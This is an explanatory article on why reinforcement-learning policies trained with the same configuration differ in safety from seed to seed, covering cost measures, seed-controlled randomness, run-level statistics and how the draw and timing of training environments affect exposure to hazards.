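# Why reinforcement-learning policies trained with identical settings differ in safety from one random seed to the next

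## What does a random seed control, and how is the safety of a policy measured?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, usually in a simulator, from numerical feedback on its actions. Researchers use it to train controllers for robots and vehicles, to play games, and to refine language models. Many parts of training involve chance, so two runs with the same code, settings and amount of practice usually produce different controllers, and one may run into obstacles far more often than the other. When that happens, a safety test of one controller is a poor guide to how safe the other is.

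A *configuration* is everything the experimenter fixes before training: the algorithm, its numerical settings (the hyperparameters), the program that generates training environments, and the amount of training. A *run* is one complete training process under a configuration.

### Policies, episodes and costs

A run produces a *policy*, a rule that takes the current situation (the *state*) and outputs an action, or a probability for each possible action. In most current work the policy is a neural network. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out. At every step the policy receives a *reward*, a number that is higher when the task is going better, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode.

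A separate number, the *cost*, measures safety and increases whenever something unsafe happens. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, adds cost when a robot hits an obstacle, breaks a speed limit, rises above a height limit, puts a forbidden leg on the ground or leaves the permitted area. Some of these violations add a flat one unit per step, so a robot that spends 40 steps of an episode above the speed limit finishes with a cost of 40.

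The standard way to put reward and cost together is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, a cost function, and a cost budget d. Write R for the return of an episode and C for its total cost. The task is then to find the policy that solves

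maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over all the episodes the policy could produce. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use the common budget of d = 25 with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. At one unit per unsafe step, a policy may spend 2.5% of a full-length episode in violation, on average, and still meet the constraint.

The constraint limits only the average cost, so a particular episode can still exceed d, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Experimenters have to estimate E[C] from a finite set of test episodes. The training algorithms also use the average. Many maximise E[R] − λ(E[C] − d) and raise the penalty weight λ while the measured mean cost exceeds the budget. Tetteh and Fleming point out that two policies with the same mean cost give the same violation in this formula, however differently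 their costs are spread across episodes.

### Three measures that can disagree

Papers on safe reinforcement learning report at least three different things under the name of safety.

The first is the mean episode cost, the average of C over the test episodes. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when this figure is below 25.

A *violation rate* is the share of test episodes in which some safety condition fails. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, count an episode as a violation when its total cost C exceeds the budget d. They also report a catastrophe rate, the share of episodes with C above 4d.

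The *safe-episode fraction* is the share of test episodes in which the safety condition holds at every step. The strictest common condition allows no unsafe events. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the corresponding constraint, which requires the policy to stay inside a safe set of states for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ.

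The violation rate and the safe-episode fraction add up to one if both use the same condition, but they often use different ones. For example, an episode with a cost of 3 is within a budget of 25 but is not free of unsafe events. A "violation rate of 10%" is therefore hard to interpret unless the condition is stated.

Here are three invented policies, ten test episodes each, with a budget of 25:

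| Policy | Cost of each episode | Mean cost | Episodes above 25 | Episodes with no unsafe event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 20 | 20% | 80% |
| B | 22, 22, 22, 22, 22, 22, 22, 22, 22, 22 | 22 | 0% | 0% |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 32 | 5 | 10% | 0% |

A, B and C all satisfy the constraint on mean cost. C has the lowest mean cost, B never exceeds the budget, and A has by far the most clean episodes, so a developer could truthfully present any of them as the safest.

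*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives an inequality that links the measures: the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps in it. This holds because every episode with an unsafe state has at least one unsafe step. A tight enough budget on the mean would therefore guarantee that most episodes have no unsafe states, but guaranteeing this for 95% of episodes would require a budget of 0.05. At d = 25 the inequality is uninformative, since a probability can never exceed 1. A mean within budget also doesn't guarantee that most episodes are within budget. For example, a policy with cost 26 in 96 episodes out of 100 and cost 0 in the other four has a mean of 24.96.

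Trained policies show the same kind of disagreement. On PointGoal1, a task in which a simulated robot travels to goals among hazards, Tetteh and Fleming tested three runs of the constrained policy optimisation algorithm for 100 episodes each. The mean cost was 19, below the limit of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

The total cost of an episode doesn't show how many unsafe steps occurred in a row. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) illustrates two paths with similar total cost, one with eight consecutive unsafe steps and the other with at most three. For a robot crossing a hot surface, the number of consecutive unsafe steps could matter more than the total.

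A policy can also score well on every one of these measures by doing nothing, so cost figures need to be shown with the return. In Tetteh and Fleming's vision–language study, none of the 1,000 test episodes on a simulated racing track reached even the first of seven stages, and the policies with low cost were mostly those that had driven less far.

### What the training seed feeds

A random-number generator uses a formula to compute a long sequence of numbers from a starting number, the *seed*. The sequence looks random, but the same seed always produces the same sequence. The *training seed* starts the generators used in training. In Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, one function passes a single seed to the generators in Python, the numerical library NumPy, and PyTorch, which runs the neural networks.

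Those generators can feed the following parts of a run:

- The initial weights. A neural network starts from random numbers, so two runs differ before either has seen any data.
- Exploration noise. During training the policy picks some of its actions at random, to find out what they lead to.
- Minibatch order. The algorithm updates the network on small random batches of past experience, and the seed decides which experience goes into which batch.
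- Starting states, and any chance events inside an episode.
- The draw of training environments. Where a task comes in many versions (maps, levels, sets of physical parameters), the generator decides which of them the policy practises on and, in schemes that keep adding environments during training, when it first meets them.

Small differences between training runs tend to grow in reinforcement learning because the policy collects its own training data. A slightly different network takes a different action, reaches a different state, and learns from different data, which changes its later actions too. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this a cascading effect. They gave each source of randomness its own seeded generator and checked that repeated runs produced identical network weights. They then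 let one source vary at a time and found that a single source was enough to change the results substantially.

The code determines how many of these sources of randomness a single seed controls. In one experiment in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) change the learner's and the environment's seeds together from run to run. In *TANDEM*, a study of cooperating agents by Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026), the main seed sets the initial weights, the sampling of actions and the minibatch order, but a fixed formula assigns a practice world to each training episode. All the methods in that study train on the same 12,000 or so worlds in the same order, and changing the main seed would not change those worlds. Five seeds in one paper can therefore cover more sources of randomness than five seeds in another.

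A seed does not control everything. Many operations on graphics processors give slightly different results each time unless the programmer makes them deterministic. According to Stable-Baselines3's *RL Algorithms* page, the same seed need not reproduce a result on another platform or another release of PyTorch, and a user who attaches an environment to a model after creating it has to seed that environment separately. The size of the number also has no meaning. Runs with seeds 42 and 43 should be no more alike than runs with seeds 42 and 9,000, and a seed that gave a safe policy under one configuration may not give one under another.

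### Training seeds and evaluation seeds

After training, the experimenter freezes the policy and scores it on test episodes. The *evaluation seed* determines the map, starting position and traffic in those episodes, but does not affect what the policy learned. If the experimenter uses the same evaluation seeds for every policy, differences in the scores come from the policies.

In Tetteh and Fleming's driving experiments, the training seeds are numbers such as 42, 123 and 456, and each finished policy drives 50 test episodes with evaluation seeds 10000 to 10049. All 50 test scenarios come from the pool used for training. The simulator has 10,000 training scenarios. It divides the seed by 10,000 and uses the remainder to select a scenario, so evaluation seed 10000 leads to scenario 0 and 10049 to scenario 49. The training code did not record which scenarios each run used, so there is no way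 to tell how many of the 50 a given policy had already trained on.

They also had to hold the traffic constant and start a fresh simulator each time, because the simulator reshuffled traffic at every restart regardless of the scenario number and carried state over from one episode to the next. A second simulator ignored the requested seed, so they used 200 unmatched random episodes per run instead. Saleh Abadi and colleagues keep the training and test pools separate, training on worlds numbered 301 and up and running the final test on worlds 201 to 300.

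### Why the run is the unit of repetition

Suppose a policy fails in 100 of 1,000 test episodes. Its true violation rate on episodes of that kind is then very probably within two percentage points of 10%. But this policy is only one data point for predicting the violation rate of the next run with the same configuration, and one data point can't show how much the rate varies between runs.

Patterson and colleagues compare training runs to rats in a study of animal learning. A laboratory that wants to know how well a subspecies of rat learns mazes tests many rats, because rats differ by birth and upbringing. Runs similarly differ in their initial weights and in the data they encounter. Sending one rat through the maze a thousand times would measure that rat very precisely, but it would not show how well the subspecies learns.

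*Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) describes a policy that chooses doses in simulated early drug trials. Under one setting, five runs with different seeds picked the correct dose in 53.8% to 58.1% of trials. That range was larger than the estimated sampling error of the test set, so more test trials would have made each figure more precise but would not have removed the differences between seeds.

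The choice of unit also changes how certain a conclusion looks. On the hardest driving setting, Tetteh and Fleming compared two training methods, using ten runs of each and 50 test episodes per run. The catastrophe rate was 31.6% under one and 19.4% under the other, a difference of 12.2 percentage points. They resampled whole runs to get a 95% interval of 3.2 to 21.8 points for this difference. If they had treated the 500 episodes per method as independent observations, the interval would have been about 7 to 17.5 points, little more than half as wide, and would have greatly understated the uncertainty.

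Such an interval can't be calculated from only one run per method. Saleh Abadi and colleagues trained one policy per method and task, tested each on 100 held-out worlds, and state that their significance tests compare only those particular policies. But in the abstract they call TANDEM the best method on eight of nine set-ups, which is a claim about training runs they did not do.

Four figures commonly summarise a set of runs. Take five runs with violation rates of 4, 6, 7, 9 and 24%.

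- The mean is the sum divided by the number of runs, here 10%.
- The standard deviation measures how far single runs typically lie from the mean, here about 8 percentage points.
- A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments, here roughly 0 to 20%.
- The min-max spread is the gap between the best and the worst run, here 20 points.

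*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) distinguishes the standard deviation, which describes the variability across runs, from the confidence interval, which describes the uncertainty of the mean. Readers often mistake the interval for a range in which most runs fall, but a run can lie outside it without anything being wrong, as the worst run in the example does at 24%. With more runs, the interval shrinks towards a point, while the standard deviation approaches its true value. The min-max spread can only stay the same or grow as runs are added, so a spread from three runs is not comparable with one from twenty.

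The mean may not represent any individual run. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 policies with one standard algorithm on a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The average return was about −425, but most policies scored near −450 and a smaller group scored near −250.

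## How large are the differences in safety between runs with the same settings?

An early demonstration of differences between seeds measured return rather than safety. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with the same algorithm and hyperparameters, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves (return plotted against training time) within each group. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test comparing them gave p = 0.0016. The experiment shows that five runs per method can make two identical methods look convincingly different, but not how often this happens, because the paper plotted only one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five.

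### Driving in simulated traffic

Safety figures for individual runs are harder to find, but Tetteh and Fleming report them for 36 driving policies in their vision–language study. The simulator, MetaDrive, assembles road maps from blocks and fills them with traffic. Maps have three blocks on the easy level, five on the medium and seven on the hard, and traffic is three and a half times as dense on the hard level as on the easy one. A collision adds cost but doesn't end the episode, so a car that starts colliding early can keep accumulating cost for the rest of its 1,000 steps.

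The baseline algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, uses the adjustable penalty weight λ described earlier, with a budget of 25. Each run had a million training steps. On the hard level, the catastrophe rate (the share of episodes with a cost above 100) ranged from 14% to 60% across ten runs, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With 50 test episodes per policy, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 6 points, so most of the variation comes from real differences between the policies.

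The difference is starker at the medium level, where four of the five baseline runs had mean costs between 193 and 255, roughly eight to ten times the budget. The fifth, with seed 789, had a mean cost of 17, so a researcher who trained only that run would have reported a policy that satisfies the constraint.

Seed 789 also gave the safest baseline policy on the hard level. The study's own method adds a small reward when an image model classifies the scene as safe-looking. With this bonus, however, seed 789 gave the least safe policy on both levels, with a catastrophe rate of 40% on each.

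The study also contains an accidental replication. Tetteh and Fleming had trained a second set of policies to test a recalibrated version of the bonus, but the recalibration never took effect in the driving simulator. The second set therefore has the same effective configuration as the first. The catastrophe rates of the two sets were:

| Level | First set | Second set | Difference | Lowest and highest run in either set |
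|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32.7% (3 runs) | 25.2% (5 runs) | −7.5 points | 8% and 50% |
| Medium | 28.0% (5 runs) | 21.2% (5 runs) | −6.8 points | 6% and 44% |
| Hard | 19.4% (10 runs) | 27.6% (5 runs) | +8.2 points | 0% and 48% |

Violation rates moved in the same directions and slightly further, by 8.3, 9.2 and 10.8 points.

Chance alone often produces gaps this large between small sets of runs with the same configuration. Tetteh and Fleming checked this with a permutation test, which reassigns the runs to the two sets in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the one observed. This happened in 54% of reassignments on the easy level, 43% on the medium level and 29% on the hard level, as one would expect when both sets have the same configuration. The comparisons are useful for showing the size of such gaps, which was about seven or eight points in all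 three.

The improvement the study set out to measure was not much larger. The bonus lowered the catastrophe rate on the hard level by 12.2 points. Using the second set of runs instead of the first would have given an improvement of 4.0 points, and pooling all fifteen runs gives 9.5. The bonus lowers the rate in all three cases, though by different amounts. Tetteh and Fleming likewise consider the direction of the effect detectable, because the interval over ten runs per method excludes zero, but call its size imprecise.

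Some of the low catastrophe rates may come from policies that hardly drive. With the bonus, 28.6% of the hard-level episodes had zero cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for the baseline. These episodes are concentrated in two of the ten runs. So two runs can differ in how much the car drives as well as how carefully, and the catastrophe rate alone doesn't distinguish between these differences.

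### Repeating a run with the same seed

Four of the hard-level seeds (42, 123, 456 and 789) appear in both sets. The average catastrophe rate for these seeds differed by 11.5 points between the sets, so the seed alone did not determine the policy. The difference between the full sets was smaller, at 8.2 points.

The published averages imply that the fifth run in the second set, with seed 1024, had no catastrophes in its 50 episodes. The other four runs averaged 23.0% in the first set and must have averaged either 34.5% or 11.5% in the second. An average of 11.5% would require a rate of 92% in the fifth run, far above the highest rate in either set, so the average was 34.5% and the fifth run's rate was zero. In the same set of five, the same configuration also produced a policy with a catastrophe rate of 48%.

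The testing procedure probably didn't cause the mismatch. When Tetteh and Fleming repeated five test episodes under the controls described earlier, they got identical returns, costs and episode lengths. The differences between the repeated runs must then have arisen during training, from some source of randomness that the seed didn't control.

Repeated runs also differed on FormulaOne, the simulated racing track where no policy reached the first stage. In five pairs of runs with the same settings on the middle level, the return differed by up to 47%. In four of the pairs, one run's cost was more than double the other's at some point in training.

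On the hardest FormulaOne level, Tetteh and Fleming trained the same five seeds twice. These are the mean episode costs during the last ten of the 50 stretches into which they divided training, again with a budget of 25:

| Training seed | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 16.1 | 21.6 |
| 123 | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| 456 | 32.6 | 12.1 |
| 789 | 24.1 | 21.5 |
| 1024 | 17.4 | 12.7 |

Seed 456 had the highest cost the first time, well over the budget, and the lowest cost the second time. The picture changes if one looks at only the very last stretch of training, where seed 123 had the highest cost and seed 1024 the lowest on both occasions. Five pairs are too few to tell whether a seed makes any lasting difference to how safe its run turns out. They are enough to show that the seed doesn't determine it. (Cost on this track partly reflects how far the car gets, so these figures are better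 evidence about repeatability than about safe driving.)

This means that anyone checking a published safety result may need the saved network weights, because the code and the list of seeds may not be enough to recover the policies that the researchers tested. Tetteh and Fleming advise people who repeat their experiments to try to reproduce the averages over seeds and the intervals around them, and not to expect any single run to come out the same.

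### Equally successful policies can differ in safety

In *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*, Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021) trained a simulated boat to reach random targets on moving water without hitting obstacles. The policy receives 15 distance readings from a laser scanner, plus the direction and distance of the target.

They measured safety by checking three rules mathematically, without running test episodes. One rule was "if there is an obstacle close by on the left, go straight or turn right". For each rule, the method divides the region of possible inputs to which the rule applies into small boxes and computes bounds on the network's outputs inside each box. It then adds up the boxes in which the network can break the rule, which gives an upper bound on the share of the region in violation.

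Policies trained from three seeds with PER, an algorithm that chooses among seven steering actions, violated the rule about obstacles on the left in 9.3%, 5.3% and 0.0% of the region. The models had similar returns, and training with PER reached a success rate of about 95%, so a developer looking only at task performance would have had little reason to prefer one seed to another.

A second algorithm, PEPPO, sets the power of the two motors directly. Its figure for the same rule was 1.3% for all three seeds, but its figures for the rule on obstacles on both sides were 3.6%, 6.3% and 3.1%.

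The calculation uses no test episodes, so luck in the choice of episodes can't explain these differences. But Marchesini and colleagues trained ten runs per algorithm and report only the three with the highest success rates, using the five best models from each, so the spread over all ten could be larger. The 9.3% violation figure is also a share of the input region rather than of voyages. The calculation gives equal weight to every combination of readings in the region, including some that the boat may never meet.

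### Learning from a fixed record

In another study, adding runs barely changed the results. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) covers *offline* learning, in which the policy learns only from a fixed record of past episodes. The paper's method, O3SRL, controls a simulated ball, car, drone or four-legged "ant" that has to travel down a corridor or in circles. The cost budget is 5 per episode, much stricter than the usual 25. The researchers divide the measured cost by the budget, so any value up to 1 counts as safe.

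They first trained with three seeds and later reported results for six, with 20 test episodes per policy. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the normalised cost across runs:

| Task | Three seeds | Six seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, corridor | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Car, corridor | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Drone, corridor | 0.68 ± 1.18 | 0.74 ± 0.67 |
| Ant, corridor | 0.14 ± 0.10 | 0.17 ± 0.19 |
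| Ball, circle | 0.06 ± 0.07 | 0.26 ± 0.25 |
| Car, circle | 0.11 ± 0.16 | 0.04 ± 0.10 |
| Drone, circle | 0.23 ± 0.34 | 0.02 ± 0.04 |
| Ant, circle | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.02 ± 0.03 |

All sixteen averages are within the budget, and the largest change is 0.21, or about one unit of cost per episode. On seven of the eight tasks, the standard deviations are so small that no single run can have exceeded the budget. This is good evidence that a configuration can produce similarly safe policies across seeds.

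The drone in the corridor is the exception. Its average cost over three seeds was 0.68, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Because cost can't be negative, the standard deviation can only be that large if two of the policies had almost no cost and the third had a cost of about 2.04, twice the budget. The average still counts as safe. The six-seed figures also imply that at least one run exceeded the budget.

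The six-seed results also don't appear to be the three original runs plus three new ones. For the circling drone, the first three runs had an average cost of 0.23, so adding three more could not bring the average below 0.11, yet the reported six-seed average is 0.02. Unless one of these figures is a misprint, Chemingui and colleagues must have retrained or retested some of the first three policies. The costs were low both times, so this doesn't count against the method's stability.

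Training on a fixed record doesn't by itself make safety consistent across seeds. It removes one way for small differences to grow, because an offline policy can't drift towards different training data, but other algorithms trained on the same records gave very different results from seed to seed. On the circling-ball task, CCAC had an average cost of 10.19 times the budget, with a standard deviation of 17.65. By the same arithmetic as before, two of its three runs had almost no cost and the third had about 30 times the budget. On the task with the drone in the corridor, another method, CPQ, had two clean runs and one at about seven times the budget.

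O3SRL can also become unstable. When Chemingui and colleagues had it adjust its penalty weight every 100 training steps instead of the usual 10, the circling drone's cost rose from 0.23 ± 0.34 to 4.87 ± 7.77. The fixed record was the same, so stability also depends on the details of the algorithm.

### Which tasks show large differences?

Tetteh and Fleming provide the clearest comparison between tasks. They used the same two methods and the same cost budget in a much simpler setting, where a car has to reach a goal in a room with eight puddles and one moving box. They trained six policies per method, three of them for twice as long as the other three, and tested each for 200 episodes. Catastrophe rates ranged from 11% to 16% with PPO-Lagrangian and from 8.5% to 15.5% with the bonus.

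These ranges are compatible with no difference in safety between the runs. If every policy had a true rate of 13%, chance in 200 test episodes would produce a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and the observed standard deviations were about 2 and 3 points. On the hard driving level, however, the variation was about twice what chance would produce.

The driving levels have varied maps, random traffic during training and long episodes, while the room has a single kind of layout and episodes half as long. It seems plausible that more varied training environments lead to larger differences between runs. But the two tasks differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

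Differences also tend to be small where violations are rare in every run. The easiest FormulaOne level has no obstacles and assigns no cost to hitting a wall, so every run of every method had a cost of zero. Most of the O3SRL results are also close to zero. A low average over a few runs is weaker evidence of safety, because CCAC could easily have produced two runs in a row without violations and looked perfectly safe.

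Mean cost may also vary less between seeds than other measures do when the training algorithm holds it near the budget. In the CRAX robot tasks, Tomilin and colleagues found that three such algorithms kept cost close to the budget under most hyperparameter settings, though this is evidence about changing the settings rather than the seed. The回 result also doesn't extend to the hard driving level, where every baseline run had a mean cost more than twice the budget.

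A small spread between runs can still matter if the effect under study is also small. The five dose-allocation runs described earlier differed by only 4.3 points in how often they chose the correct dose. Even so, the runs varied too much for *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* to conclude that either of the two learning rates it compares is clearly better.

Some methods rule out differences in safety by design. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) add a final layer to the policy that checks each action before the robot takes it. If the action would leave the robot with no safe way back to a small region that they have proved safe, the layer replaces it with the nearest action that keeps a way back open. They report 100% safety on a lane-keeping task and on a drone flying loops.

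This guarantee doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so it should hold for every run. It requires an exact model of how the robot moves and a starting state with a safe way back. Runs can still differ in return. They can also differ in how much room the robot has to move, because the fallback policy that brings it back to safety is learned in training.

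## How does the seed decide which environments a policy trains on, and when?

When the training seed controls which environments are drawn, two runs with the same settings can train on different dangers. How much this matters depends on how training uses the environment generator. Experimenters may draw a set of environments once, draw a new environment for every episode, add environments to a set during training, or choose environments based on the policy's results.

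### A fixed set drawn once

In the simplest design, the generator produces a fixed set of environments before training starts, and the policy trains only on those, so a single draw affects the whole run.

Suppose a hazard, such as a patch of ice on a bend, occurs in 2% of the environments the generator can produce. The probability that n independently drawn training environments all lack ice is 0.98ⁿ. About 36% of runs with 50 training environments would therefore never include ice, compared with about 2% of runs with 200.

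In an experiment with five such runs, each with its own set of 50 environments, the probability that all five encounter the ice is 0.636⁵, or about 10%, and the probability that all five miss it is 0.364⁵, or about 0.6%. In the other 89% of experiments, some runs encounter the ice and others don't. With 200 environments per run, only about 8% of experiments would be mixed in this way.

The measured difference in safety between these runs depends on how many of the test environments are icy. Suppose that a policy that never encountered ice in training violates the safety condition in 90% of icy environments and 3% of others, while a policy that did encounter ice violates it in 3% of all environments. If a fraction h of the test environments is icy, the safe-episode fraction is 0.97 − 0.87h for the first policy and 0.97 for the second.

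| Icy share of the test environments | Run that never met ice | Run that met ice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (the generator's own mix) | 95.3% | 97% | 1.7 points |
| 30% | 70.9% | 97% | 26.1 points |
| 100% | 10% | 97% | 87 points |

Each row compares the same two policies on a different test mix. Across many runs with 50 training environments, the standard deviation of the true violation rate would be 12.6 points on the 30% suite and 0.8 points on the generator's own mix. Even 1,000 test episodes per policy would barely be enough to detect the 1.7-point gap on the generator's own mix. A small test set can also miss the ice by chance, as a training set can. With 50 test environments from the generator, this happens 36% of the time, and the two policies then have the same expected score.

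If the policy will be used in conditions like those the generator produces, 1.7 points is the actual difference in failure rate between runs. But a small difference on that mix of conditions isn't evidence that every run has learned to handle ice.

Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, measured the same kind of dilution. They trained ten policies with different seeds to steer a ship past another vessel under three rules about giving way, and tested each in 10,000 random scenarios. The ships complied in 95.7% of scenarios, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point across runs. However, a rule applied in only 21% of scenarios, and the rest counted as compliant automatically. Where a rule did apply, compliance was 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Dilution explains most of the difference between the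 two standard deviations, since 21% of 6.3 points is 1.3 points.

A harder test can narrow the differences between runs. Müller and colleagues also tested these ten policies on scenarios that a search program had built to provoke violations. Compliance where a rule applied fell to 35.9%, and the standard deviation fell to 2.8 points. Runs differ most on dangers that only some of them have learned to handle, and perform alike on those that none can handle.

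### When every training environment contains the hazard

In the ice example, a run either meets the hazard or misses it. In other tasks, every environment contains the hazard, but the layout varies. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) used five-by-five grids, each with one goal and one lava cell. Every run therefore trained with lava present, but on only some of the possible layouts.

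Kenton and colleagues trained policies with deep Q-networks, a method that estimates the future reward of each action, until performance on the training grids converged. Even policies trained on 1,000 grids walked into lava on new ones. In earlier work that they cite, policies in similar grids generalised perfectly, but only after training on 10,000 grids.

They then used CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin, with lava as the only danger. They trained five policies for each of four training-set sizes (10, 25, 50 and 200 levels) and plotted each policy's catastrophe rate on unseen levels. Policies that performed perfectly on a small training set could still have catastrophes on new levels.

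These experiments measure how poorly safety carries over from a limited set of environments, but not how much the draw of that set contributes to differences between runs. Kenton and colleagues do not state whether each seed received its own levels. They mention different initialisations when describing the five CoinRun policies, which suggests that all five trained on the same set. If so, the spread between them came from initial weights and other chance events. For the gridworlds, they trained nine policies per method but report only the averages.

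There is a theoretical reason to expect the draw of training levels to matter. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, treat these levels as random samples of a larger task. If a policy is fixed in advance, its expected return on a random set of levels equals its expected return on the whole task, because sets that are too easy and sets that are too hard average out. But training adjusts the policy to the particular set drawn. The best policy for that set does at least as well on it as the best policy for the whole task, but does no better than that policy on the whole task and may do worse.

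The difference can arise because a policy gains from recognising a particular level and following a memorised route through it. Bertran and colleagues compare this to speed-running, where a player who knows every upcoming danger takes the fastest path, a habit that is reckless on an unfamiliar level. Two runs trained on different levels would memorise different routes and could therefore fail in different places. The theory is about return, so extending it to safety is an inference.

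### A new environment for every episode

Under *domain randomisation*, the generator produces a fresh environment for each episode, so a run is unlikely to miss a moderately rare hazard. If 2% of environments have ice, a run of 10,000 episodes will include about 200 icy ones, with a standard deviation of 14, and nearly all runs will have between 170 and 230. The timing of the first icy episode also varies little relative to the length of training. The chance of no ice is 13% in the first 100 episodes and practically zero in the first 500.

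Chance matters again for much rarer hazards. If one environment in 10,000 is dangerous, 37% of runs with 10,000 episodes never include a dangerous one. With enough episodes, all runs include dangerous environments about equally often, but every policy may still get too little practice in them.

A rare hazard can make every run unsafe without making the runs differ. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test task called ToyLevels, in which a character falls down a map and has to steer past obstacles. Only 0.01% of episodes start above a narrow, difficult passage. The published settings imply at least 770,000 episodes per run, of which about 77 would start there. Every run is therefore likely to include the passage, but 77 attempts scattered through 770,000 episodes give the policy very little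 practice.

The ten ship policies described above also trained on a new random scenario in every episode. Each run had 20 million steps and episodes of at most 80 steps, so it included at least 250,000 scenarios. If a rule applied in about a fifth of them, as in the tests, every run had tens of thousands of encounters in which the ship had to give way. A lack of such encounters therefore can't explain why compliance varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, when the limited number of test scenarios would produce only about 1 point.

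The policy also affects which situations it encounters inside an environment. All ten ship policies faced the same kind of test scenario, but the share of scenarios in which a rule applied had a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points across runs. A ship that turns away early can avoid an encounter altogether, and a policy that does so in training gets less practice at giving way.

Some simulators draw each episode's scenario from a large but finite pool. In Tetteh and Fleming's driving experiments, a million training steps are enough for only about 1,000 full-length episodes, a tenth of the number of scenarios in the pool. If episodes ran to full length, two runs that drew scenarios independently would share only about a tenth of them. Training on different scenarios could therefore have contributed to the large differences in safety between runs, even on test scenarios from the same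 pool, but this can't be checked because the training records are missing.

### A set that grows during training

When environments join the training set one by one, it also matters when each one joins. Suppose the set starts empty and gains one environment at a time until it has 100, with 1,000 practice episodes after each addition. Each episode uses an environment picked at random from the current set. If 2% of new environments are icy, as before, runs divide as follows.

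| First icy environment arrives at | Share of runs | Practice episodes in that environment |
|---|---|---|
| Additions 1 to 10 | 18.3% | 2,358 to 5,187 |
| Additions 11 to 90 | 65.5% | 116 to 2,258 |
| Additions 91 to 100 | 3.0% | 10 to 105 |
| Never | 13.3% | 0 |

An environment added at addition k receives 1,000 × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/100) episodes on average. This is 2,358 for k = 10 and 62 for k = 95, so the policy trains 38 times as much on the earlier environment. The first icy environment has a 1.7% chance of arriving at exactly addition 10 and a 0.3% chance of arriving at exactly addition 95. If it arrives at addition 10, the remaining 90 additions will also include about two more icy environments on average, whereas if it arrives at addition 95, there will probably be no more.

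Suppose also that a policy needs 500 episodes on ice to learn to avoid sliding. If ice arrives at addition 10, the policy reaches 500 episodes soon after addition 16. If ice arrives at addition 95, the policy gets only 62 episodes and probably still slides most of the time. In 16% of runs, the first icy environment arrives after addition 61, too late to provide 500 episodes by itself. Another 13% of runs never include ice. The finished training sets of the early and late runs both contain ice, so an experimenter would need to know when it was added to explain why one of them is unsafe.

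Meeting hazards early in training does not always help. Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020) found in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that their driving policies learned more slowly when difficult scenarios came too soon, so they first trained the policies in ordinary traffic for 200,000 steps.

Many training schemes test the current policy on candidate environments and add only some of them, instead of drawing additions at random as we have assumed so far. This considerably changes the odds that a given environment is added. For example, a policy that has not yet trained on ice might have the same violation rates as before, 90% on ice and 3% elsewhere.

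If the scheme adds only environments in which the policy fails, the icy share of additions is 0.02 × 0.90 / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03), or 38%, and the chance that ten additions include no ice is under 1%. If it adds only environments that the policy already handles, the icy share is 0.02 × 0.10 / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.97), or 0.2%, and the chance that 100 additions include no ice is 81%. Adding failures should therefore make it much more likely that all runs include the same hazard, and adding successes should make it less likely. The first scheme needs extra testing because it tries about 21 candidates for each one it adds.

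### Adding scenarios in which the policy fails

*Falsification* is a search for conditions under which a system breaks a stated rule. Wang and colleagues used it to train a braking assistant and an adaptive cruise control for a car following another vehicle. After initial training in ordinary traffic, they ran the search every ten training rounds. Each search produced ten scenarios in which the policy collided or reversed. Each scenario specified a starting position, a speed and an acceleration pattern for the car in front. The policy then trained on scenarios picked at random from these.

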